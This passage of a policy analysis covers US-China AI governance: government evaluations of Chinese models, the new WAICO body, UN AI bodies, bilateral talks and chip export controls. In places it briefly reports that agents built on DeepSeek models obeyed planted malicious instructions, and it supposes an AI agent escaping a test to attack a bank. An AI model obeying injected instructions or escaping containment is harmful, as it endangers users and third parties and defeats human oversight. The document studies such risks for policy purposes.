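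These readings are compatible, and they fit the evidence better than exclusion does. Foreign institutes, and the hope of working with them, gave Chinese experts an argument to use at home. If that is right, the prospect of a seat helped to create a Chinese counterpart, and the Network could have asked for more in return for a seat, such as a counterpart with its own testing staff or the power to examine unreleased models.

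### Testing Chinese models without China

Government institutes have meanwhile tested one Chinese model after another. CAISI usually runs the published weights on its own servers.

| Published | Tester | Chinese model | What the test found |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | CAISI | Three DeepSeek models | The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks |
| December 2025 | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking | 40% on the cyber test Cybench, against 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 |
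| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind overall |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About six months behind overall and four on cyber tasks |
| July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | Reached step 17 of 32 in a simulated attack, against 28.5 for the best American models |

GLM-5.2's lag in months is calculated from the release dates of the American models it matched. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a range of four to seven months for cyber tasks, and the GLM-5.2 result fits that range. The eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro isn't directly comparable because it covers five fields.

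To combine many tests into one figure, CAISI borrows a method from school exams called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which each 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, which gives the eight-month gap.

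The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro seemed only about two months behind. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, which makes deliberate selection less likely, but a different set could still give a different gap. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that the gap is widening on CAISI's chart but roughly constant on Artificial Analysis' index. The article adds that CAISI probably has a political agenda.

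Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, the two institutes ran only some of their cyber tests on it, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from one benchmark, the 41-task ExploitBench. They first published the results on 23 July 2026, before the developer was due to release the weights. The limits of this test suggest how much harder the work would become if Chinese developers stopped releasing weights.

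Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models. The institutes did not name those models, so outsiders can't fully check the comparison. Small differences in scores also mean little, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% on the same benchmark in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint one. The simulated company network had no defenders, so completing the attack shows only that a model could break into a small, poorly protected system.

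The scores also don't measure how much danger each model poses to the public. The testers switched off system-level safeguards on the American models, which ordinary users can't do. They left the Chinese models' built-in safeguards in place, although anyone who downloads those models can remove them. A weaker model with removable safeguards may be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that refuses to help.

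Some of the findings on safeguards would help Chinese developers and regulators. In 2025, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American agents to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. In 2026, CAISI tried the most effective of 31 public attacks of this kind on another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, and none succeeded, so the weakness isn't inherent to Chinese models. But GLM-5.2 didn't refuse any of ten trial tasks to develop a cyber exploit, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

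### How the scores entered the argument over controls

CAISI tests Chinese models because President Trump's AI Action Plan requires it to publish evaluations of them. The plan also requires it to assess the state of international competition in AI. When CAISI released the first report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. He also called reliance on foreign AI dangerous.

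The report's advice on hijacked agents was useful to everybody, but a Chinese developer could reasonably have seen the report as a whole as advertising for its competitors. If CnAISDA joined the Network, it would sit beside CAISI, whose results the Commerce Secretary had used to promote American AI. CAISI also measures political censorship. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese government talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. A Chinese member would be very unlikely to agree to a joint test of censorship.

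People outside government drew their own policy conclusions from the gap. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported UK AISI's finding that the gap was narrowing alongside David Sacks's argument that the United States can't afford to slow down AI with excessive regulation. Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* reported that analysts thought the release of Kimi K3 showed the limits of American chip controls. They were reacting to the model's size and abilities, and the joint cyber test came out later.

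It is therefore mostly commentators who link the evaluations to export controls. No official appears to have publicly cited one of these scores as the basis for a decision on chips, and the scores couldn't show whether the controls work anyway. Supporters of controls can take a gap of eight months as proof of success, and opponents a gap of four months as proof of failure. Judging either claim requires knowing how large the gap would be without controls, which no test of finished models can measure.

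Several Chinese developers told Graylin and colleagues that chip controls make AI less safe, because a developer short of computing power will cut back on testing. They may be partly right, but Graylin and colleagues also found that Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of following rules and give it little priority in research. A developer with more chips could just as well use them on training its next model instead of on testing.

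### What rivals could share, and the main objection

Proposals for sharing cover almost every row of the table. CnAISDA's launch document suggests exchanging good practice and agreeing on warning thresholds for systems that could cause a catastrophe. It also proposes that the international community keep up with the most advanced AI systems, which might require access that American companies would refuse. *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends joint tests, staff exchanges, and mutual recognition, under which each institute accepts tests run by the others. It acknowledges that sensitive data is an obstacle.

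Graylin and colleagues describe a more cautious plan from a session at the Shanghai conference. Each country would keep its own rules, but they would agree on names for types of AI incident, a format for reporting them, and thresholds for deciding which are urgent. They could also add a set of tests that both sides recognize. The precedent is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies agreed on how to avoid dangerous encounters while remaining adversaries. Several Chinese participants also volunteered support for an international standard for safety tests, modeled on the IAEA.

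The main objection is that knowing how to evaluate a model also helps to improve it. Singer and colleagues report that American policymakers are wary of technical cooperation with China because it might inadvertently strengthen dual-use capabilities, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. For example, a tester can use a set of automatically scored hacking tasks to measure a model, but a developer can use the same tasks as training material by letting a model attempt them thousands of times and rewarding it for each success.

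This is a convincing reason to withhold hazardous tasks and elicitation methods. It is a much weaker reason to withhold a common vocabulary or a way of calculating margins of error, which don't make a model better at anything. Much of that is already public, so refusing to discuss it with Chinese testers would protect very little.

The subjects that rivals can most easily agree on are also the ones whose tests are most dangerous to share. According to Graylin and colleagues, Chinese regulators are more likely to cooperate against criminals or terrorists who use AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons than on the risk of losing control of AI. Canada's institute would keep test data on cyberattacks and these weapons secret.

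The two sides could avoid this problem by sharing conclusions but not test questions. Each would run its own secret test and report in an agreed format that a model had passed a certain threshold, on how many tasks, and with what margin of error. Mutual recognition would have to apply to individual tests rather than to a general verdict that a model is safe, because a Chinese verdict might partly mean that the model avoids politically sensitive subjects.

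Neither side would have much reason to trust the other's secret tests at first, so they could begin with a public test on models that both can download, such as GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, and compare scores and logs. Neither would have to reveal anything confidential. China wouldn't need a seat in the Network either, because the two governments have already promised to exchange testing practices in their bilateral dialogue. If their scores differed by more than the margins of error, they would have to find out why before either could rely on the other's warnings.

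## Weighing China's own organization, the United Nations and bilateral talks

China and the United States could run such a joint test without sitting on any committee together. They can already deal with each other on AI outside the Western-led bodies, through WAICO, the United Nations' scientific panel and dialogue, and direct talks. A government that refuses a rival a seat will probably meet it in one of these settings instead, so the value of a seat depends partly on what these alternatives can do.

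### What WAICO's founding agreement provides

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025. The first 29 states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, and Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Thirty-eight states have now signed.

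The agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it, according to an account of its articles by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Russia's government then accepted it by decree, as Kazakov (2026) reported on 18 November in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) says the agreement takes effect on 26 November. But it gives the same date for the Russian decree, and China and Russia are only two of the three states required, so the date may apply to the decree alone.

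WAICO's Council makes its decisions in plenary sessions, where two-thirds of the members form a quorum. It looks for consensus first. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. Magliveras worries that very few states could then run the organization, though his figures are slightly too low. He thinks one vote could carry a decision among three members and 13 votes among 29, but neither reaches two-thirds of a quorum. If nobody present abstains, the correct figures are:

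| Member states | Quorum | Fewest votes that can carry a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

No member, including China, has a veto. If all 38 states voted, it would take 13 to block a decision. China's influence will come from hosting the Secretariat and being the only member whose developers are close to the frontier.

The agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI. WAICO's tasks include matching states that need AI with suppliers, training people, encouraging open-source development, and aligning its members' strategies, governance rules and technical standards. None of the functions Magliveras lists allows it to test a model, inspect a developer or stop a release. He suggests that WAICO could produce legally binding principles without a new treaty, but its members have not yet shown that they want to be bound.

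WAICO's funding rules are unusually open. Member states pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, which has ten classes of countries plus an extra one for the least developed. WAICO can also take money from other governments, companies and individuals, and earn revenue from joint projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, which must not distort the organization's purposes. The agreement sets no budget figure, so it is not yet clear whether WAICO will have enough money to do much. If Chinese technology companies paid for most of its training, members would have reason to ask whether the training favored those companies' products.

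### Testing three predictions about WAICO

Guey and colleagues finished their comparison of fifteen AI bodies in June 2026, a month before the signing, and included three predictions about WAICO. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University. The team acknowledges that others might score some of the bodies differently, and it has not formally tested whether a second coder would agree. The list of members is a better test of their argument because it doesn't depend on their judgement.

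They predicted that WAICO's members would mostly be developing countries that are largely absent from Western-led bodies. This has proved correct. SESEC's list of 37 members has 16 from Asia, 13 from Africa, five from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Europe (Belarus, Georgia and Serbia). None belongs to the G7 or the European Union.

They also predicted that WAICO would not impose a political condition on membership. This is correct on paper, since the agreement opens membership to all states and sets no criteria. But the Council has to approve each application, and it could reject an applicant for political reasons without breaking any written rule. An American application would test whether membership is open in practice.

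The third prediction was that few states would belong to both WAICO and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a group founded in 2020, mostly by advanced economies, around human rights and shared democratic values. GPAI had 44 members after it merged with the OECD's work on AI in 2024. Three of them, Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, are on SESEC's list. If WAICO's 37 members were a random selection from the UN's 193, the expected overlap would be about eight:

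37 × 44 / 193 ≈ 8.4

An overlap of three is therefore small, as predicted. But none of the three predictions was especially risky. When Guey and colleagues wrote their draft, reports had already said which regions the invited states came from, and no G7 government was ever likely to be a founder. A bolder prediction would have been that members would follow WAICO's guidance where it conflicts with other guidance.

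Their larger claim is that WAICO is the only standing organization that is open to every state and puts sovereignty and development first. Their own scores make this less clear. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics is open to all states, gets the same top mark as WAICO for attention to development, and scores +1 on their orientation index, halfway between the UN dialogue's 0 and WAICO's +2. Whether WAICO is unique therefore depends on the cutoff chosen.

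Another of their findings is already out of date. They gave WAICO one point out of five for formal structure, tied for the lowest in the set with China's 2023 initiative and a BRICS statement. The agreement has since given WAICO a charter, voting rules, a defined membership, budget rules and provision for a secretariat. It would now score four or five on the same scale, at least equal to GPAI's four, though the score measures only what exists on paper, not how well it works.

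### Competitor, complement or caucus

Guey and colleagues offer three readings of WAICO: a competitor to the Western clubs, a complement to the UN, and a caucus where developing countries agree on a position before taking it elsewhere. They think the third fits best.

WAICO competes with the Western-led bodies over standards and rules, which its founding agreement lists among its tasks. *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, an opinion article in The Business Times, argues that WAICO can shape how the world uses AI without formal authority. It could do this through training and equipment. Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI application centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to Caixin Global (2026). An official who has learned on Chinese systems may later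 write purchasing rules that suit those systems. But 1,000 places a year is few for the whole developing world, and the promises are China's own, not part of a WAICO budget.

WAICO has no testing programme, so it does not compete with the Network's main work. It also has not drawn many states away from Western-led bodies, because most of its members had no seats on them.

The dates are compatible with the claim that exclusion from the Network led China to create WAICO, since Li proposed it eight months after the Network's first meeting. However, SESEC traces WAICO's main principles, respect for sovereignty and AI as a public good, to China's 2023 initiative, which predates the Network. American policy also gave China an opportunity unrelated to the Network. When Xi promoted WAICO to Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea in 2025, Trump had already flown home, and his government had rejected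 efforts to regulate AI in international bodies, according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Exclusion may have affected the timing, but I think China would have wanted an organization like this anyway.

The second reading, that WAICO complements the UN, has support in the agreement, under which WAICO is to promote convergence with the UN's work. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also attended the signing. But WAICO is outside the UN system, and Magliveras asks how the UN could leave it out of any later drafting of global rules if WAICO had already produced workable ones. WAICO could then help the UN while competing with it.

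The member list only partly supports the caucus reading. India, Nigeria and Egypt are not on SESEC's list, so WAICO can't claim to represent developing countries as a whole. Its members also want different things. At the Shanghai conference, Kazakhstan's president offered to host a regional office, while Cambodia's prime minister asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power. Chinese developers are short of advanced chips, so China may find computing power harder to provide than places on training courses. Brazil, Kenya, Senegal and Serbia also have ties to Western-led bodies that they might not want to risk for a common position. The next UN dialogue on AI, in New York in 2027, will show whether WAICO's members speak as a group.

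### What the United Nations can add

The UN already includes both rivals, so it doesn't have to decide whom to admit or risk offending anyone by refusing. The General Assembly agreed on the terms for two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, with at most two from any one country. It summarizes the evidence each year without recommending particular policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and others, with the 2026 meeting in Geneva. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI.

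The United States opposed the UN panel. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. American scientists still joined, alongside Chinese ones, because members don't represent their governments. The International AI Safety Report has a similar arrangement, and its expert panel included China even when China refused to sign a summit text.

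The United States did take part in the first Global Dialogue, in July 2026. It argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap, open models as a public good that could reduce inequality, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which relays Reuters reporting. Neither government had much reason to change its position, because one was addressing how regulation would affect innovation and the other who gets access to AI.

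Magliveras is scathing about the UN's record. He points out that neither new body can produce binding law, and that governments aren't discussing a treaty on AI. That objection is fair for anyone who hoped the UN would regulate frontier developers. But the UN is better placed to give poorer countries a risk assessment that neither rival wrote and to help them build expertise, and the objection matters less for those tasks. More than 20 countries, including China, have joined a UN network for building AI capacity, and Guterres said in Shanghai that the UN would soon propose a development fund for AI, according to Caixin Global.

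Guterres also called for mutually recognized governance standards, including standards for testing models. The Network's guidance covers many of the same topics. If its members offered that guidance to the UN as a starting point, China could comment on it without joining the Network, and the members would reveal no secrets.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's technology. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

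Biden and Xi achieved more than their officials had. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, China had refused to sign the military AI text in Seoul, which contained much the same principle. The Seoul text covered many other military uses, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a rival may accept a principle in a short bilateral statement even if it won't sign a longer document with dozens of other signatories. The Lima statement was also easy to agree to, because neither side can inspect the other's nuclear command systems to check compliance.

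Official talks then lapsed. In July 2026, more than two years after Geneva, the two governments were still preparing for their first AI talks under Trump, according to TNW. At their Washington summit that September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, CBS News reported.

The two governments described the deal differently. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and presented the new term as one the leaders had agreed on. China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026), and Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of "super intelligence". The difference is harmless while both sides mean the same technology, but it would cause trouble if one of them later argued that "super intelligence" covers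 only the most advanced systems and that an accident with an ordinary one doesn't have to be reported.

Trump also did not want to share much. "I'm not looking to open it up", he told reporters, and he put the American lead at a year or more. In the tests described earlier, the lead was closer to six or seven months. Exchanging results could correct his estimate, but a president who thinks a large lead keeps his country safe might want to go faster after learning that it is small.

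An incident channel could still be useful. If an AI agent escaped from a test at an American company and attacked a Chinese bank, Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the American government and retaliate. With a working channel, American officials could tell them within hours what had happened and which servers to block. The channel would need named contacts who answer at any hour, a shared definition of an incident, and a rule on what each side must disclose. Chinese officials would also need a way to check the American account, since a government that had ordered the attack could call it an accident.

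A channel of this kind would not reveal hidden progress. It carries news of failures after they happen, but pacing depends on knowing what a rival has built before it is released.

Xi's call for coordination on safety included keeping AI under human control when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. His request is compatible with Trump's opposition to global rules because it was for coordination between only two governments. Trump said "No problems are ever solved by refusing to talk about it" at the start of a three-way meeting with Xi and Vladimir Putin, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026), although he wasn't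 speaking about AI.

The three presidents issued a declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The summary in *APEC Summit* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, does not mention AI. The declaration was an obvious opportunity to bring Russia into the Lima principle on nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi also agreed to draw up a plan to stabilize relations and expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Neither the meeting nor the plan commits them to anything specific on AI.

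### Who has the authority to talk

No single American office can make a deal on AI safety with China. The Commerce Department houses both CAISI, which could exchange test methods with Chinese experts, and the bureau that decides which Chinese organizations to restrict. The White House science office would need an exemption from the Wolf Amendment to spend money on bilateral work with China. Senior officials also disagree. The week before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department was taking too long to restrict certain chips, according to an Associated Press report relayed in Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably wonder whether a promise from one department would bind another.

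China has a similar problem, because its foreign ministry led the delegation in Geneva but other agencies supervise the companies. The Cyberspace Administration reviews AI services before they reach the public, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology controls two of CnAISDA's member institutions. The legislative session that ratified WAICO also removed that ministry's head, Li Lecheng, as Xinhua reported, just as the new dialogue was due to begin. Diplomats who must refer every technical question to another ministry can agree on principles much more easily than on a test.

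Unofficial dialogues avoid some of this because their participants don't need permission to explore an idea. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held one on AI and national security since 2019. Its participants worked on a shared glossary and were discussing limits on military AI years before the Lima statement. Officials can adopt such a principle faster if people they trust have already tried out the wording, though the timing doesn't prove that the dialogue led to the statement.

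Scientists hold their own talks, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose participants include Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines for AI development, including a rule that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Neither government has adopted that rule. The scientists' proposal gives diplomats a draft to start from, but somebody with authority over developers still has to accept it and find a way to check compliance.

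Unofficial talks can also lead each side to overestimate how much the other's views count at home. The Chinese participants often have close ties to the state, while the Americans may be former officials with no influence on the current administration. It helps if serving officials attend as observers, or if participants brief them soon afterwards.

### Comparing the three

| | Speed | Coverage | Depth | Likely effect on rivalry |
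|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | Signed within a year of the proposal, but slow to ratify | 38 states, only one with developers near the frontier | Training, supply and common positions | Sharpens the contest over rules |
| United Nations | Nearly two years from the leaders' mandate to the first dialogue | All states | Shared science and open debate | Small |
| Bilateral talks | First session due two months after the September deal, following a gap of over two years | Two states with nearly all the frontier developers | Potentially incidents and test results | Could ease the pressure for speed, but hasn't stopped chip controls |

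Bilateral talks look fastest, but they may be slower than their schedule suggests. Trump and Xi agreed on a Board of Trade in May 2026, and it first met, by video, on 13 November. If officials needed six months to start discussing subjects such as farm exports, they could easily need longer for AI.

Which countries need to take part depends on the risk. The American and Chinese governments are enough to address dangers from the most advanced AI developers, because nearly all of those developers are American or Chinese. Misuse requires wider participation, because police and hospitals in every country need to know how to respond. The UN and WAICO can reach those countries in a way that bilateral talks cannot, although training people to respond does not make a dangerous model safer.

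The alternatives also affect different kinds of competition. WAICO gives China somewhere to promote its own AI rules, so it is likely to intensify competition over rules, and it does nothing to slow development. The UN lets both rivals make their case to the same audience but doesn't require either to concede anything. Only bilateral talks could change what each government believes about the other's unreleased models, and those beliefs matter most for the pressure to develop AI faster. The talks haven't protected China from new restrictions, such as the November chip controls.

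Bilateral talks suit sensitive subjects better than a seat in the Network does, because no third country sees the material and either side can stop at any time. But the freedom to stop also makes the talks fragile. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", and the Geneva talks didn't survive a change of president. The superpowers' cooperation on nuclear inspections lasted longer partly because the IAEA had staff and regular meetings that continued when relations were bad. A test method or incident format that the two governments work out together would be more likely to last if a standing body, such as the Network or a UN agency, later maintained it.

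The United States could respond to China's invitation to join WAICO with a small experiment, sending an observer instead of becoming a full member. Full membership would give Washington one vote among 39 and lend legitimacy to an organization it sees as a competitor. An observer could read draft standards before the members adopt them. In return, the Network could offer CnAISDA an observer seat in a working group on statistical methods, where it would learn little that isn't already public. Trump's hostility to global rules makes such an exchange unlikely for now, though observers in either body wouldn't have to accept any rules.

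## Coordinating export controls with the rival inside or outside

Export-control regimes add a technology to their shared list only when every member agrees, so a rival that is a full member can often block the listing of a technology that the other members want to deny it. An observer in WAICO or the Network couldn't block the members' decisions.

### How a control list works

A control list describes goods, software and technical knowledge by properties that an exporter can measure, because a ban on selling "advanced chips" would be too vague to enforce. A member proposes an entry, experts negotiate the thresholds, and the members adopt the result by consensus. Each government then writes the entry into its own law and handles its own licences.

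The European Union's chip entries use Total Processing Performance (TPP), a measure of peak computing power, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). The EU controls any chip with a TPP of at least 6,000. Since 20 November 2026 it has also controlled data-centre chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 6,000 if their performance density is at least 5.92:

performance density = TPP / area of the chip's advanced logic dies in square millimetres

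A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,400 and dies covering 400 square millimetres has a density of 6.0, so the exporter needs a licence. If the dies covered 600 square millimetres, the density would be 4.0 and the exporter wouldn't need one. The density test covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine into a powerful system.

Governments share a list of controlled goods because a control often fails when only one supplier country imposes it. If the United States alone restricts a machine that Dutch and Japanese companies also make, the buyer gets it from them and the American manufacturer loses the sale. A regime therefore needs all the main suppliers as members, but each new member can also block additions to the list.

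### From CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. It had 17 members by the end, none of them from the Soviet bloc. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the bloc needed the others' agreement, so one objection could stop a sale.

The Soviet Union still obtained controlled technology despite being excluded from CoCom. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold it equipment for making quieter submarine propellers, although both countries were CoCom members. From the mid-1980s, when the members saw China as a counterweight to Moscow, they also relaxed their controls on China without admitting it.

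CoCom closed in 1994, and its members agreed on a successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, in December 1995. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, governments had by then decided to work on removing obstacles to Russia's access to high technology. Russia joined the new regime and gained easier access to Western technology at about the same time, but both followed from the collapse of the Soviet Union.

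Russia's entry also shows that a state can abandon an entry condition after it joins. In 1995 Russia cleared the way to join by promising the United States that it would sign no new arms contracts with Iran. It withdrew the promise in 2000, when it was already a member.

The Wassenaar Arrangement has 42 members, including Russia but not China. Each member decides for itself what to export, but a single member's objection can block a new control.

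### What Russia has blocked since 2022

Russia has used its veto selectively since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The research institute SIPRI found that the export-control regimes still made small updates to their lists in 2025, but that a Russian veto blocked several additions to Wassenaar's lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) confirms that the members updated their lists that year.

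Russia has blocked controls on items including quantum technology, advanced computing chips, and equipment for making and testing semiconductors, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). This gains Russia little technology, because US, EU and Japanese sanctions already restrict sales to Russia. An analysis quoted by WorldECR (2024) suggests that Russia values its seat for the international status and the power to veto proposals that could harm it. The missing controls probably matter more for exports to countries under lighter restrictions, such as China.

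The other members can't easily remove Russia, because it would not vote for its own expulsion. In January 2024 American and European officials discussed a "Wassenaar minus one", which meant either excluding Russia or carrying on without it, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*. They eventually let Russia remain a member and coordinated controls without it.

The United States and several partners coordinated export controls by passing similar national rules within a few weeks of one another. On 6 September 2024 the United States expanded its controls on quantum computing, chipmaking equipment and a new type of transistor. The Netherlands acted on chipmaking equipment the next day, and Japan on semiconductors and quantum computing the day after. Norway followed in October. The American rule waived licences for many exports to countries with equivalent controls,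 which gave partners a commercial reason to match it.

The EU took longer, because its common list can include only commitments that member states have accepted under international agreements. In May 2024 Valdis Dombrovskis, then its top trade official, welcomed plans for EU controls on items "where formal adoption is blocked by Russia", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *EU pursuing new law to adopt Wassenaar controls vetoed by Russia* (2024). A year later the member states confirmed they had accepted the commitments anyway. The European Commission could then add the items to the list as a separate "500 series". The quantum entries cover quantum computers and the cooling systems and amplifiers they need, according to Mondaq's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025). The data-centre chips added in November 2026 came from a second round of such commitments.

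Since 26 of Wassenaar's 42 members belong to the EU, more than half of the regime now controls these items despite the veto. The main drawback was the delay, as the EU's controls came more than a year after the American ones. Members such as Turkey and India also have no duty to adopt entries that the regime never approved.

States could work around Russia because each already had the legal power to control its own exports. If China joined the Network, the other members could work around it too, because each institute can test models without the others' permission. A veto does more damage in a body whose members can only act jointly.

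### China inside one regime and outside another

China belongs to only one of the three older export control regimes that deal with weapons of mass destruction, the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime but has never been admitted, and it does not belong to the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological items.

| Regime | What it covers | Russia | China |
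|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom (1949–1994) | Arms and dual-use goods | Outside, as part of the Soviet Union | Outside |
| Wassenaar Arrangement (since 1996) | Conventional arms and dual-use goods | Founding member | Outside |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (since 1975) | Nuclear materials, equipment and technology | Founding member, as the Soviet Union | Member since 2004 |
| Australia Group (since 1985) | Chemical and biological items | Outside | Outside |
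| Missile Technology Control Regime (since 1987) | Missiles, drones and their parts | Member since 1995 | Applied in 2004, still outside |

Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group promise not to supply reactors to countries, other than the five recognized nuclear powers, that keep some of their nuclear plants closed to inspectors. Pakistan keeps some of its plants closed, but after joining the group China built two more reactors there at Chashma, arguing that an older agreement covered them, and then two larger ones near Karachi. China has also used the group's consensus rule to keep India out.

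American officials opposed China's entry into the Missile Technology Control Regime because Chinese companies were still exporting missile technology. China had promised to follow the regime's main limits from outside, and in 2002 it issued a control list that closely resembles the regime's own. But the United States sanctioned Chinese companies in 2023 and 2024 for supplying Pakistan's missile programme.

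China continued disputed exports of both nuclear and missile technology to Pakistan, although it belonged only to the nuclear regime. Two regimes are too few to show that membership has no effect, and nobody knows what China would have sold if it hadn't been a member. Still, the two cases give little support to the idea that membership was decisive.

Bilateral bargains have a clearer record. China has promised to restrain its exports in return for access to American technology, though the restraint has not always lasted. In 1997 China promised not to start any new nuclear cooperation with Iran, and the United States then let a long-stalled agreement on nuclear trade with China take effect. In November 2000 China promised not to help other countries build missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and the United States waived sanctions and agreed to resume licensing satellite launches on Chinese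 rockets. Less than a year later, the United States sanctioned a Chinese company for missile sales to Pakistan.

Who a control targets matters more than whether the regime is open or closed. The Soviet Union helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group during the Cold War because the group restricted other countries' access to nuclear technology. China might likewise join an agreement to keep dangerous AI models and hacking tools away from criminals and terrorists. But it has no reason to help write a list of chips that it can't buy, and the other members would be unwise to let it.

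### American chip controls since 2022

The United States has imposed its main chip controls on China as national rules, without waiting for a regime to agree.

| Date | Measure | Effect on Chinese access |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment going to China | Tighter |
| 17 October 2023 | Stricter thresholds, and licences for chips bound for Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries | Tighter |
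| 2 December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and on more chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| 15 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, with licences for advanced chips worldwide | None, since the government never enforced it |
| April 2025 | A licence requirement for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for China | Tighter until August, when officials began granting licences |
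| December 2025 | Trump announces that he will allow licensed sales of Nvidia's stronger H200 | Looser |
| 16 November 2026 | Licences for computing power rented abroad and for chips going to five more countries | Tighter |

The last rule closes a gap in the 2023 one. Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy the best chips, but they appeared free to rent time on them abroad, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as companies built data centres there, partly for Chinese customers.

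### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes these main changes:

- Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre, wherever it is, will use them to supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Officials will decide case by case.
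- Data centres that already supply such customers must get a licence within 90 days to continue.
- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States and the exporter meets reporting requirements.
- Chip manufacturers have fewer ways to show that a customer's design falls outside the controls.
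- The AI Diffusion Rule formally ends.

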